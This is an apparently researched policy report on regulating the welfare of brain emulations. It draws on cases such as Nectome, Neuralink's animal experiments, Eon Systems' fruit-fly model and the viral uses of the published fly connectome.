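Nectome is a start-up that plans to preserve the brains of people who have just died, so that someone might later revive them or build emulations of them. Its founder, Aurelia Song, helped develop a method that fixes the brain with chemicals before cooling it. In 2018 the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after a critical report in *MIT Technology Review* (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*).

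The method works only if it begins within minutes of death, before the small blood vessels of the brain close. Staff therefore need to know when a client will die, so in practice the client must use an assisted-dying law. *Nectome*, by Harms, an AI researcher who visited the company in March 2026, gives the most detailed account of its plans. Harms wants the company to succeed and bought two preservations, but he is open about its weaknesses. By the time of his visit, the team had practised on pigs and donated bodies but had not yet preserved a paying client. It was looking for a house near Portland, Oregon, where a dying person could spend up to two nights with family, take the prescribed drugs and have the operation in the next room. The company planned to charge a standard price of $250,000.

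Oregon suits this plan because it accepts people from other states. Vermont dropped its residency requirement for assisted dying in May 2023 and Oregon followed two months later, according to The Hospitalist's *Traveling To Die*. Clients must still have a prognosis of less than six months, convince two doctors and usually wait fifteen days. But the company may have first come to Oregon for other reasons. Harms's account suggests that Song moved to the area around the time of the pandemic, when Oregon still limited assisted dying to its own residents. Silicon Florist's *If a YC alum gets its way, you'll live forever* (2026) reports that she and the chief scientist now live across the river in Vancouver, Washington.

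If Oregon changed its law, Nectome could open in Vermont or perhaps Switzerland, and it already hopes to expand to California, the East Coast and Canada. Relocating would be cheap because the procedure needs little equipment. Song first practised it on pigs in the back of a converted rental truck. The number of possible locations is also growing. New York recently became the fourteenth American jurisdiction to authorise assisted dying, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026). Its legislators had debated the question for a decade and were not competing for brain-preservation companies, so permissive laws can spread without a race to the bottom.

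Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that ethicists warn a commercial service could test the intent of Oregon's law and make consent harder to judge. A client who expects to wake up again may choose to die earlier than one who doesn't.

Only the death has to happen in a permissive state. Nectome has considered storing bodies as far away as Canada, Sweden or Norway, and anyone who later scanned a brain could run the emulation wherever they liked. The company plans to ask clients which countries, if any, their remains should never enter, and whether they would want to become an upload. Chomanski similarly suggests that people could sign a contract with a protector before being scanned. The clients' instructions would bind whoever held the body, but probably not someone who had copied the data.

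### Special zones

Some places advertise light regulation to biotechnology companies. The best known is Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, where a business can choose which country's regulations to follow or propose its own. Its medical work has mostly involved treatments meant to slow ageing. Minicircle, an American start-up, has charged about $25,000 there for a gene therapy that American regulators have not approved.

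Nobody seems to have taken brain mapping or emulation to Próspera, and there is little reason to expect it now. The zone offers freedom from medical regulators, but they have no authority over a software model of a fly anyway. A mapping group would have to ship its microscopes to an island and persuade its staff to live there. Someone who only wanted to run a finished model could rent processors from almost anywhere. Companies testing brain implants in people have a stronger motive to move, but they generally want approval in the United States or Europe eventually, and regulators there might not accept data from a lightly supervised trial.

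Próspera is also a risky place to invest. Honduras repealed the law that authorized such zones in 2022, and Próspera's promoters responded that December with an arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion. In 2024 the country's supreme court declared the zones unconstitutional. Companies may not need to leave the United States to find looser rules. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell treatments that have completed only the first stage of human testing.

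An emulation rule could make such zones more attractive. If several large countries banned distressing runs, a zone could offer a company a registered address, a local data centre and a promise not to inspect it. This would cost the zone little and might bring in fees. A rule that applied to the data or the customer, rather than to the computer, could still undermine the arrangement.

### Laboratories that stayed

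In 2008 the Bremen authorities refused to renew the permit for macaque experiments by Andreas Kreiter, a neuroscientist at the University of Bremen, which was a more direct obstacle than Logothetis had faced. Kreiter stayed, went to court and won the 2014 judgment. The German Primate Center in Göttingen also stayed, and Mice Times' *Experiments in East Asia* (2016) quotes Franz-Josef Kaup as saying that the number of animals there was fairly stable that year. Even Logothetis's old institute in Tübingen kept its animal research, and in 2019 it opened a shared animal facility where independent welfare officers monitor every project.

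The two largest American providers of cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death, are in Arizona and Michigan, neither of which allows assisted dying. Harms estimates that most of their clients are dead for more than a day before preservation begins, which probably ruins much of the brain. Moving to Oregon, which allows assisted dying, could greatly improve their results, but they have stayed where they are for decades.

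Laboratories that comply with a new rule and carry on get less attention than those that move abroad, because compliance is seldom news. Suppose a rule covers 200 laboratories, of which four move abroad, six close and 190 comply. Journalists will profile the four that moved. A later collection of those profiles will contain only laboratories that left, although just 2 percent of the 200 did.

Case reports can also understate how much research moves, because the most secretive moves leave no record. Kaup thought British drug companies had probably outsourced monkey studies to Asia, but said this was hard to prove because nobody talked about it. One European scientist said colleagues kept their work in China secret to protect their reputations. If 20 of the 190 compliant laboratories had secretly sent their most restricted experiments abroad, 24 laboratories, or 12 percent, would have moved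 some work, but the profiles would cover only four of them.

Secret outsourcing would be even easier with emulations, since researchers would not have to ship animals or book flights. To measure it, a researcher would have to list every laboratory before a rule took effect, follow all of them, and ask where each experiment ran as well as where the staff worked. Brain emulation is a small enough field that one person could draw up the first list in a few weeks.

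## How private neurotechnology companies behave under investor pressure

In the United States, much of the protection for research animals is a condition of federal grants, so a company that takes only private money can avoid it without moving its work abroad. Such companies also tend to rush, because most of them will run out of cash unless they keep impressing investors. The best-documented case is Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Haste seems to have harmed animals there, although outside investors may have had little to do with the rush.

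### Rules that depend on who pays

American rules on animal research vary with the species, the type of institution and the source of funding (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The Animal Welfare Act applies to companies as well as universities, but its definition of "animal" excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research (GovInfo). The Public Health Service Policy protects mice, but it applies mainly to institutions that take money from the Public Health Service, which includes the NIH. According to NIH, its animal welfare office oversees work that a for-profit organisation pays for only if the Public Health Service or one of three other agencies also funds it.

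Suppose two groups in San Francisco record from live mice, kill them and scan their brains. The first is at a university and has an NIH grant, so the university has filed a written assurance with the NIH, and an animal care committee must approve the experiments. The second is a company funded only by venture capital, and no federal welfare rule covers its mice. If the company also kept monkeys, federal inspectors would visit them at least once a year. But it would not have to let the inspectors into the mouse rooms, according to *Federal Regulation*, a guide by the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group.

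A private company might still treat its mice well. Many firms voluntarily set up an animal care committee or seek private accreditation, partly because universities and drug companies prefer accredited partners. State cruelty laws may also apply, though many exempt research. It is hard to know how much work has moved from federally funded labs to private companies, since nobody publishes a full count of the animals used even in federally funded research.

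In Britain, the same company would need a licence for its premises, another for the project and a third for each person who carried out procedures, regardless of who funded the work. Officials weigh the expected harm to the animals against the likely benefit before they license a project. The usual way to prepare a mouse brain for scanning is to anaesthetise the animal and pump fixative through its blood vessels, which needs a licence even though the mouse never wakes up. The EU's directive also requires companies to get projects authorised. But neither the British nor the EU rules cover the finished model, so a company in London could run it as freely as one in San Francisco.

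An American emulation standard modelled on the rules for laboratory mice would be a grant condition, so it would not apply to privately funded companies. Public funders could at least apply the condition consistently. NIH's *Regulatory References* lists agreements that already extend the Public Health Service Policy to some work funded by other agencies, such as NASA, but no such agreement would cover work funded by venture capital.

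Public research programmes also supply the private sector with people. In *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science*, Rezaei and Yao (2024) found that the BRAIN Initiative, a large American neuroscience programme, increased venture investment in neurotechnology start-ups, partly because more academics became founders or inventors. A scientist could therefore develop a mouse model under a grant's welfare conditions, then start a company and run the same model without those conditions.

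### Cash, milestones and rivals

A start-up usually raises enough money for a year or two and has to reach a visible milestone before it can raise more. For example, a company with $3.5 million that spends $250,000 a month will run out of money in 14 months. If a welfare review delays its main experiment by two months, that costs the company $500,000, a seventh of its money, even if the review is free.

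The delay may also cost the company its next round of funding. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), the median American start-up in the second quarter of 2026 was worth $23 million before new money at the seed stage and $80 million at Series A, usually the next stage. Suppose a two-month delay cuts the company's chance of reaching Series A from 40 to 35 percent, and that the company would be worthless if it didn't get there. At the median valuation, the existing owners lose $4 million on average, eight times the direct cost. In the relocation condition, C is therefore much larger for this company than for a university laboratory that is subject to the same rule but can wait.

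Implant companies have made many announcements this year, which add to the pressure on their rivals by changing what investors expect. Bloomberg Government's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026) reported that Science Corporation, founded by a former president of Neuralink, was valued at $1.5 billion in March. By November its valuation was $3.5 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026). PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion raised by 31 companies that make implants or related devices.

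| Company | Latest known round | Reported valuation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $650 million, June 2025 | $29–42 billion in private share sales | Brain implants |
| Science Corporation | $400 million, November 2026 | $3.5 billion | Retinal implant, brain devices |
| Flourish | $500 million, reported June 2026 | $2.5 billion | AI based on real neurons |
| Precision Neuroscience | $250 million, September 2026 | Just over $1 billion | Brain implants |
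| Merge Labs | $252 million, January 2026 | Not reported | Linking brains to AI |
| Eon Systems | $3.5 million seed round | Not reported | Brain emulation |

The figures for Precision Neuroscience come from Dina's *'The brain can recover'* (2026), and those for Merge Labs come from Bloomberg Government's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Of the large companies, Flourish is the closest to emulation. It studies real neurons to build AI that needs less power, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), but it isn't trying to copy any particular brain. Its funding round was more than 140 times the size of Eon's.

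Directors' legal duties probably matter less than the need for cash. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, directors must serve the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely second-guess business decisions made honestly and with care. A board could justify paying for welfare measures by arguing that they would help with recruitment or reputation. Its legal position would be weaker if it said that the measures were purely for the emulations' sake and would make shareholders poorer. Investors can also apply pressure more directly, since they often hold board seats and can refuse to fund the next round.

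### The Neuralink record

In December 2022, Reuters reported employees' complaints that Neuralink was rushing its animal experiments and causing needless suffering and deaths. Reuters had reviewed dozens of company documents and interviewed more than 20 current and former employees. Its sources estimated that the company had killed roughly 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Reuters acknowledged that the total proves little, because researchers routinely kill animals at the end of a study.

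Reuters identified four experiments, involving 86 pigs and two monkeys, in which human error weakened the results. In one, in 2021, staff implanted devices of the wrong size in 25 of 60 pigs. Employees said the company then had to repeat tests, which killed more animals. One employee had complained to colleagues that rushed schedules left people underprepared and overstressed before surgery. The haste seems to have wasted time as well as lives, and a slower schedule might have delayed the company less than its managers supposed.

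The account also links the haste to pressure from Musk, who had told employees to imagine that they had bombs strapped to their heads. In February 2022 he sent them a news story about a Swiss implant that had helped a paralysed man to walk, and wrote ten minutes later that Neuralink was not moving fast enough. The Swiss work came from the group led by Courtine, who used to fly to Beijing to operate on monkeys. Another rival, Synchron, had permission for an American human trial before Neuralink and had killed about 80 sheep, though its device was less ambitious.

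This looks like competitive pressure, but Neuralink wasn't quite in the same position as the start-up in the example above. According to PL Neuro, it had raised $205 million in July 2021, so it was in little danger of running out of cash. The demands that Reuters described came from its founder. Other investors may have wanted the same speed, but the case is better evidence of pressure from an impatient owner than of pressure from venture capital.

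In February 2022, Neuralink had responded to a complaint about its work with monkeys at the University of California, Davis, from the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that opposes animal experiments. The company said vets had put down two monkeys at the planned end of a study and six more on medical advice, for reasons including infections linked to the device. It said its critics opposed all animal research and that it was committed to treating animals humanely. It did not answer Reuters's questions in December 2022. In 2023 Musk wrote that no monkey had died as a result of a Neuralink implant, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own account of the infections.

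Regulators found much less than the employees described:

- The Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, inspected Neuralink in January 2023. It told Congress that July that it had found no violations beyond a 2019 incident, which the company had reported itself, in which a surgeon used an unapproved sealant on a monkey.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company's California site in June 2023, weeks after clearing its first human trial, and found problems with record-keeping and quality control in animal experiments.
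- The Department of Transportation fined the company $2,480 for breaking rules on hazardous materials.

The agriculture department's inspector general also opened an investigation in 2022 at a federal prosecutor's request. President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025 along with many others, and her office does not appear to have published a result.

The employees and the inspectors could both be right. The Animal Welfare Act leaves most judgements about whether an experiment is worth doing to a committee that the company appoints, and Reuters later reported that insiders dominated Neuralink's committee. Inspectors check housing, veterinary care and paperwork, so putting the wrong device in 25 pigs may be careless without being a violation. An emulation standard would need to give somebody outside the company the power to question the experiments themselves.

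Investors don't seem to have punished Neuralink either. PL Neuro records a round of $323 million in November 2023 and another of $650 million in June 2025. Together they make up 78 percent of the money it has traced to Neuralink, and both came after the Reuters report. According to 金融界's *投资者争相买入马斯克旗下资产* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, private buyers were paying prices by July 2026 that implied a value of $29 billion to $42 billion. The company had announced 21 human implants earlier that year and was aiming for 1,000 by the end of it. The bad publicity plainly did not threaten Neuralink's survival, though the company might have raised more without it.

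All of this became public because employees had seen the pigs and the records of their deaths. A team that botched an experiment on an emulated mouse could restore the model and repeat the experiment that night. Repeating the work would cost little, so the team would have less reason to plan it carefully, and a worried employee would have less to notice.

### Eon Systems and the claim of an uploaded fly

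Eon Systems is the clearest example of a company trying to build emulations. Protocol Labs, a company best known for decentralised data storage, led its $3.5 million seed round. Another investor, Untapped Ventures, says the goal is to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the same target.

Eon's seed money cannot pay for that at present prices. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops cheaper mapping methods, estimated that correcting the map of one mouse brain by hand would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Untapped Ventures expects AI to reduce the cost a thousandfold. Even then, the corrections alone would cost two to six times what Eon raised. The company must therefore raise more, and it needs results to show investors long before it has emulated a mouse brain.

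In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of the company's fly model, and the chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest. The team explained that the brain model sends a few signals, such as "walk forward" or "groom", to a simulated body that other software has already trained to walk and groom. The team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual activity shown in the video had little effect on what the fly did.

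*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. It also explains the overstatement sympathetically, arguing that start-ups need investment and investors respond more to headlines than to caveats. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. That is a reasonable point, but most people who saw the post would not have understood the post that way.

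So far, investor pressure seems to have led Eon to exaggerate, but there is no evidence that it has led to mistreatment. Exaggeration still matters for welfare because a company has reason to call its model faithful when talking to investors and crude when talking to a regulator. Andregg gave a talk on why he considered the fly a genuine upload of a living animal, according to the listing for Mox's *Michael Andregg presents the first digital animal*. If Eon made the same claim about a mouse, the principle of analogy would require it to treat the model like a mouse. Regulators could hold companies to what they tell investors, which might also make their publicity more accurate.

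Eon does not appear to have published a welfare policy, but it isn't ignoring the subject. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and digital minds, helped support Andregg's talk. Eon also lists Sandberg, who proposed the principle of analogy, and Hanson as advisers, though they can only advise. The company says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. A welfare standard would need a similar framework because its thresholds would depend on fidelity. It would be better if someone other than a company with a model to sell wrote the final version.

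The company's legal form is slightly more promising. Eon is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to some public purpose. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of those materially affected by its conduct. This would give Eon's directors a legal defense for slowing down for the sake of an emulation. It would not force them to slow down, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need at least 2 percent of the shares. Eon's stated mission is also about helping humans to flourish, so it would offer limited support to a director who put the emulations first.

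The nearest thing to an ethics code for the field comes from the Carboncopies Foundation, an American research and education charity. Its *Ethics Framework* covers moral status, oversight, personal identity, fair access, and the question of who would be responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing. The foundation calls the framework a living document and invites comments. Its ethics team also reviews concerns submitted through an online form, according to the foundation's *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*. The foundation has no power over any laboratory, and no company has to adopt the framework before raising money or buying data.

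The Carboncopies Foundation can still embarrass companies by criticizing them publicly. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it criticized Eon's publicity for putting the whole field's credibility at risk for one company's investment round. That criticism concerned scientific accuracy, so anyone could check it against Eon's own technical account. Criticizing a company over welfare would be harder, because outsiders would have to know what it had run on its private servers.

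### Oversight of the Stanford mice

Universities have more time for ethical review, and a recent Stanford experiment shows how much of it they can do voluntarily. In September 2026, a team led by Sergiu Pașca published a study of mice with more human brain tissue than any before them. The researchers bred mice without most of the cortex and hippocampus, leaving about half the usual amount of brain tissue. Soon after birth, the team transplanted four organoids, small clusters of human brain cells grown in a dish, into the empty space. The human tissue grew and connected with the rest of the nervous system.

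Cara (2026) reports in *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before* that experts reviewed the plans before the work began. Stanford then set up an external committee that included neuroscientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates. It followed the experiments for several years, and Pașca regularly presented results to it. The team also gave the mice pain relief and extra food, and tested their behaviour for worrying changes.

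Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, praises the breadth of this oversight but thinks it should have been more flexible. The mice pulled away from heat and touch much as normal mice do, but that doesn't show that pain felt the same to them. They might suffer more as the human tissue matures, or suffer just as much while losing the usual ways of showing it. They also spent less time than the other mice in the middle of a test chamber, which researchers usually treat as a possible sign of anxiety. Lavazza adds that the assessment should have counted the harm of creating such mice, including culling most of their healthy littermates.

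The legal scholar Nita Farahany and the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed that researchers assess the animals at intervals fixed in advance, and that a committee be able to order changes or stop the study if the familiar signs of distress became unreliable. Lavazza supports this proposal. It would suit emulations well because an emulated mouse might have no body with which to show distress, and its developers might change the model every week, so a single review at the start would soon be out of date.

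A university can sustain this kind of oversight more easily than a start-up can. Stanford's committee worked for several years, while the company in the earlier example had 14 months of cash. University scientists are also under pressure, since they compete for grants and for papers in *Nature*. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told Cara that some of the predictions about the mice seemed overly optimistic. He thought the promises were so heavy because the work was bound to face criticism and perhaps even legislation to forbid it. Still, a delay would probably not have closed the Stanford laboratory.

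### Restraint that companies choose

Some companies adopt welfare measures that nobody requires. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. It took effect on 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research. Anthropic adopted the ban even though it has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

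Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models trained to believe their welfare matters would be very hard to control. This objection, which is partly about safety, is weaker for an emulated mouse, because nobody would train it to hold opinions about its own status. It might well apply to a human-like emulation, which would probably care about its own treatment without being trained to. Because of this disagreement, a company that is careless about welfare would not yet be breaking a norm shared across companies.

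Anthropic's ban also costs the company very little. If it closed one account in 100,000 because of the ban, and those customers paid the average amount, its revenue would fall by 0.001 percent. The ban exempts research, where an emulation would be most likely to suffer. A company that sold painkiller tests on emulated mice might lose half its income if it adopted a ban without that exemption.

Companies have a worse record of keeping more burdensome commitments. Anthropic once pledged not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, but it dropped the pledge in early 2026 and announced a revised policy. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* recounts that Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, took significant responsibility for the change and explained the reasons, while critics saw competition winning out over principle.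 The pledge concerned safety, where a company is exposed to the danger it creates. If a company could not keep such a pledge while rivals pressed ahead, it would probably be even less likely to keep a burdensome promise made only for the emulations' benefit.

Reputation and recruitment could make somewhat more expensive welfare measures worthwhile, because there are so few specialists to hire. If a company's only expert in a key method refused to work on painful experiments, finding a replacement might take longer than a start-up can wait. But the experts would need to know about the experiments and care enough to refuse. Many employees at Neuralink did care, and the company still went on to human trials.

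Funders have more leverage than staff because they can impose a condition before a company has anything to lose by accepting it. They can also pay for any delay the condition causes. Convergent Research, a non-profit, has put $400 million into about a dozen research organisations, including E11 Bio, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*. Each typically gets $50 million to $100 million and has five to seven years to reach set milestones. A two-month welfare review takes less than 3 percent of a six-year project, compared with 14 percent of the time available to the start-up with 14 months of cash.

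If the main funders of emulation all required such a review, no company would fall behind a rival by agreeing to it. But the condition would last only while companies needed those funders. Flourish found $500 million for brain-based AI, and an emulation company that impressed similar investors could probably raise its next round without a welfare condition.

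## What the release of the fruit fly connectome shows about enforcement

A funder's welfare condition binds only people who want the funder's money, and running a published brain map costs almost nothing. On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, a Howard Hughes Medical Institute laboratory in Virginia, published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord with Google and several British partners. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and has more neurons than any earlier brain map. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, but anyone can download the result for free.

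The next day Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video in which a model built from the map moved a fly around in Minecraft. The video had millions of views within a day, and other people soon had fly models playing Doom, parking cars and trading bitcoin (Ferreira, 2026, *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*). By 26 September there were hundreds of demos, including one of a fly that lives on a Mac desktop (Webb, 2026, *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*).

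The data was available long before the publicity in September. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that HHMI Janelia released a nearly finished version on 3 October 2025 and the final one on 8 June 2026. By September, AI had also made the programming easy. Gizmodo (2026) reported that the developer of a Super Mario 64 project told users GPT Astra had written all of the project's code. Anyone could have run a model from the map at home during the eleven months before the publicity, and there is no way to find out how many people did.

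### What the programs compute

The map is in effect a very large table. For each pair of neurons, it lists the number of synapses from one to the other, and it often includes a prediction of which chemical the sending neuron releases. That prediction helps modellers decide whether a signal excites or inhibits the next cell.

Most simulations of this kind turn the table into activity with "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, each of which has a voltage. When neuron j fires, the voltage of neuron i changes by w × A, where w is a constant and A is the number of synapses from j to i, counted as negative if they inhibit. The voltage leaks back towards its resting level between inputs. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and pauses briefly.

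Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 0.2, the threshold is 5 and ten synapses connect two neurons. Each spike from the first neuron then adds 2 to the second neuron's voltage. Three spikes in very quick succession add 6, so the second neuron fires. If half the voltage leaks away between spikes, the voltage never gets above 4, and the second neuron never fires, however many spikes arrive.

In their influential 2024 model, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold and leakage rate and used one value of w, found by trial and error, for the whole brain, as Mineault explains. Even this simple model helped identify neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

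The hobbyists' main contribution was to connect such models to outside systems, such as video games. In one Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program translates neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells. In a living fly, cells of this type respond to punishments such as electric shocks and help the fly learn what to avoid. The program contains a crude counterpart of punishment, which its developer added on purpose and livestreamed. Anyone writing a welfare standard that covered flies would have to decide whether to allow this.

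### Doubts that the models feel anything

Mineault tells worried onlookers that nobody has uploaded a fly and nobody is tormenting one. Most of the demos whose source code he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, was trained heavily on one song, made little use of visual input and couldn't play other songs. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in other projects, where developers put a flexible trained controller on top of the fly's wiring or adjusted the connection strengths until they got the right output.

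The missing loop is a good reason to deny that these models are uploads. It is a weaker reason to deny that they are conscious, because a paralysed person can still feel pain. A better reason to doubt that they are conscious is how much they leave out, including the true strength of each synapse and the brain's changing chemistry.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests asking whether a randomly connected brain would produce the same behaviour. Regulators could use this as a test. If an inspector scrambled a model's wiring and the fly still played Beat Saber, the original wiring would contribute little to the behaviour, and the operator would have a fair case for an exemption. Early results of such comparisons are mixed. Popular AI describes an October preprint in which the fly's real wiring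 outperformed scrambled wiring on two artificial cognitive tasks, and another study that found no consistent advantage on a hashing task. The test would distinguish models that use a brain's organisation from those that only claim to, though it would not directly show whether a model feels anything.

Webb, a technology writer, also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. The demos still make Webb queasy, partly because the map came from a living animal, which Webb places somewhere between a rock and a person on a scale of sentience, and partly because there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. Webb asks what people who show no respect for a fly's brain will do with a cat's or a baby's. But Webb calls it absurd to stop the experiments, given that scientists have used millions of living flies, and asks only that people begin to practise respect and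 gratitude.

Some people on Reddit were more alarmed, and one suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. Still, there has been little public demand so far for governments to regulate these programs. The September projects show that people can reuse a map quickly and cheaply once it is public, but they cannot show how people would respond to a ban, because there was no rule to break.

### Where a law could take hold

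A welfare rule could apply when researchers kill the animal, image its brain, reconstruct the wiring or run the model. The entries in this table are judgements that assume researchers work openly and the map is public.

| Stage | How easily it moves | Who can see it | Welfare law that applies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing and preparing the animal | With difficulty for mammals, easily for flies | Staff and vets; inspectors in some countries | None for flies; licences for mice in Britain and the EU; depends on the funder for mice in the United States |
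| Imaging the brain | With difficulty | Microscope suppliers, funders, the host institution | None |
| Reconstructing the wiring | Fairly easily, though skilled people are scarce | Employers, funders, computing providers | None |
| Running a fly model | Instantly | Only the user, unless they post it | None |
| Running a mouse model | Within hours, on rented processors | The computing provider sees the rental but perhaps not its purpose | None |
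| Running a human model | With difficulty, because few sites are big enough | Chip suppliers, electricity companies, data centre staff | None |

Existing law is strongest at the first stage, where the number of subjects is smallest. One male fly died for the Janelia map. If 1,000 people each ran a mouse model 1,000 times, an animal ethics committee would have reviewed one death and none of the million runs. The committee could approve the killing on condition that the laboratory controlled who received the finished map. This would extend an existing power to a stage that no welfare law covers.

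Imaging is easy to observe because suitable electron microscopes are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. A government could require suppliers to report sales, though the reports would become less useful if expansion microscopy, which uses light microscopes, replaced electron microscopy. Reconstruction is visible mostly because it takes so many people. Forty-four years of labour could mean, for example, 22 people working for two years, with managers and a grant to pay for them. Januszewski and Jain hope to reduce manual correction so that groups can map larger brains within reasonable budgets. If they succeed, a small team could do the same work without attracting much attention.

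*The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a Minecraft add-on that comes with its own copy of the connectome. The add-on drops every connection with fewer than five synapses and packs the remaining 6.3 million into about 23 megabytes, less than a minute of phone video. If Janelia switched off its servers, every installed copy would keep working.

Private companies can start from public maps too. The Transmitter reports that Eon Systems assembled its virtual fly from three datasets that other people had published.

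The hobbyists were easy to find because they wanted an audience. A ban would remove their reason to post, but they could still run the models. A ban might still work on people who publish software under their own names. Webb notes that one of the Mario projects makes users supply their own copy of the game. Its developers copied a fly's brain but apparently avoided copying the game, presumably because Nintendo can sue. This somewhat supports Chomanski's proposal to let outsiders sue on behalf of emulations, at least where the operator is known.

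### Which models an inspector could find

A fly model runs on a home computer, where no inspection scheme that a free country would tolerate could find it. By the estimates given earlier, a mouse emulation would need about 16 AI processors and a human emulation about 20,000.

Sixteen processors fit in two standard servers. With cooling, they might draw 20 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home car chargers. Twenty thousand would draw more than 20 megawatts, which needs its own grid connection and is hard to hide from the electricity company. An inspector who found the building would still need access to the machines or their records, because a data centre running an emulated person looks from outside like one running a chatbot.

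A size threshold would at least keep the list of sites to check manageable. If the world has 100 million AI processors, no more than 10,000 sites can have 10,000 or more each. Governments could keep a register of such sites, and might want one for other reasons. A register that started at 16 processors could have over six million entries, nearly all of them irrelevant.

Falling costs would move each kind of model down this scale. If the number of processors needed for a given emulation halved every two years, a mouse emulation would fit on one processor after eight years. A human emulation would take about 21 years to shrink from 20,000 processors to 16, the number a mouse emulation needs today. These dates depend on the assumed rate, and a better way to compress models could suddenly bring them forward. A rule based on size would have to lower its threshold every few years, and each time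 it would cover many more people who have nothing to do with emulation.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought it safer for brain emulation to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Early arrival would also help inspectors. Governments will have some years when they can find every copy if the first human emulation needs a whole data centre. But if the map comes only when computers are far cheaper, the first copy may be as hard to find as a mouse model is now.

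A zebrafish larva, the first animal that European law would protect, has fewer neurons than a fly, so a comparably simple model of its brain would also be small enough to run on a home computer. A welfare standard for that species would have to rely on people's willingness to comply or on control of the data.

### Open data or controlled access

HHMI Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page* offers the fly data under a CC BY licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they credit the source. Janelia cannot withdraw that permission from people who keep to the licence's terms, so it couldn't add a welfare condition now.

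The owners of a future mouse connectome could instead make users apply for access and sign an agreement, or keep the data on their own computers and let approved users run models there. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million people, already has most researchers work on its own platform rather than download the data. A similar platform for emulations could block some runs and log every run, so that inspectors have the records they need.

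A single leak would be enough to defeat controls on access to the data. Scaled by neuron count, a mouse model would take up 1 to 2.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A signed agreement wouldn't bind a stranger who later found the file online. Copyright might not protect the owners either, since American copyright doesn't cover facts such as synapse counts. Every laboratory with a map would also have to take part. If five laboratories mapped a mouse and each independently had an 80 percent chance of keeping its data under control, the chance that all five succeeded would be about 33 percent.

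Secrecy would also harm animals. When one laboratory publishes a map, others don't need to kill and scan their own animals to get one. Outsiders would also find it harder to check what a model is. Mineault could explain what the viral flies were doing because some developers had published their code. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at Janelia, told The Transmitter it was unclear whether Eon's fly was any more accurate than a random network, because Eon hadn't published the details. A regulator applying the principle of analogy would depend on outside experts for such judgements.

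Eckersley and Sandberg argue that making emulation technology open makes it safer if the people running emulations can keep their computers secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively expected that computers could be kept secure, so they recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" examines whether emulation could be catastrophic, and suggests that openness would make it safer if computers can be kept secure. That argument is hard to apply to the welfare of emulations. Good security protects an emulation from thieves, but not from an abuser who owns the computer. It may even make abuse harder to detect, because the encryption that stops a thief from reading the machine's memory also stops an inspector. So even if computers could be kept secure, it would not follow that openness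 was good for emulations.

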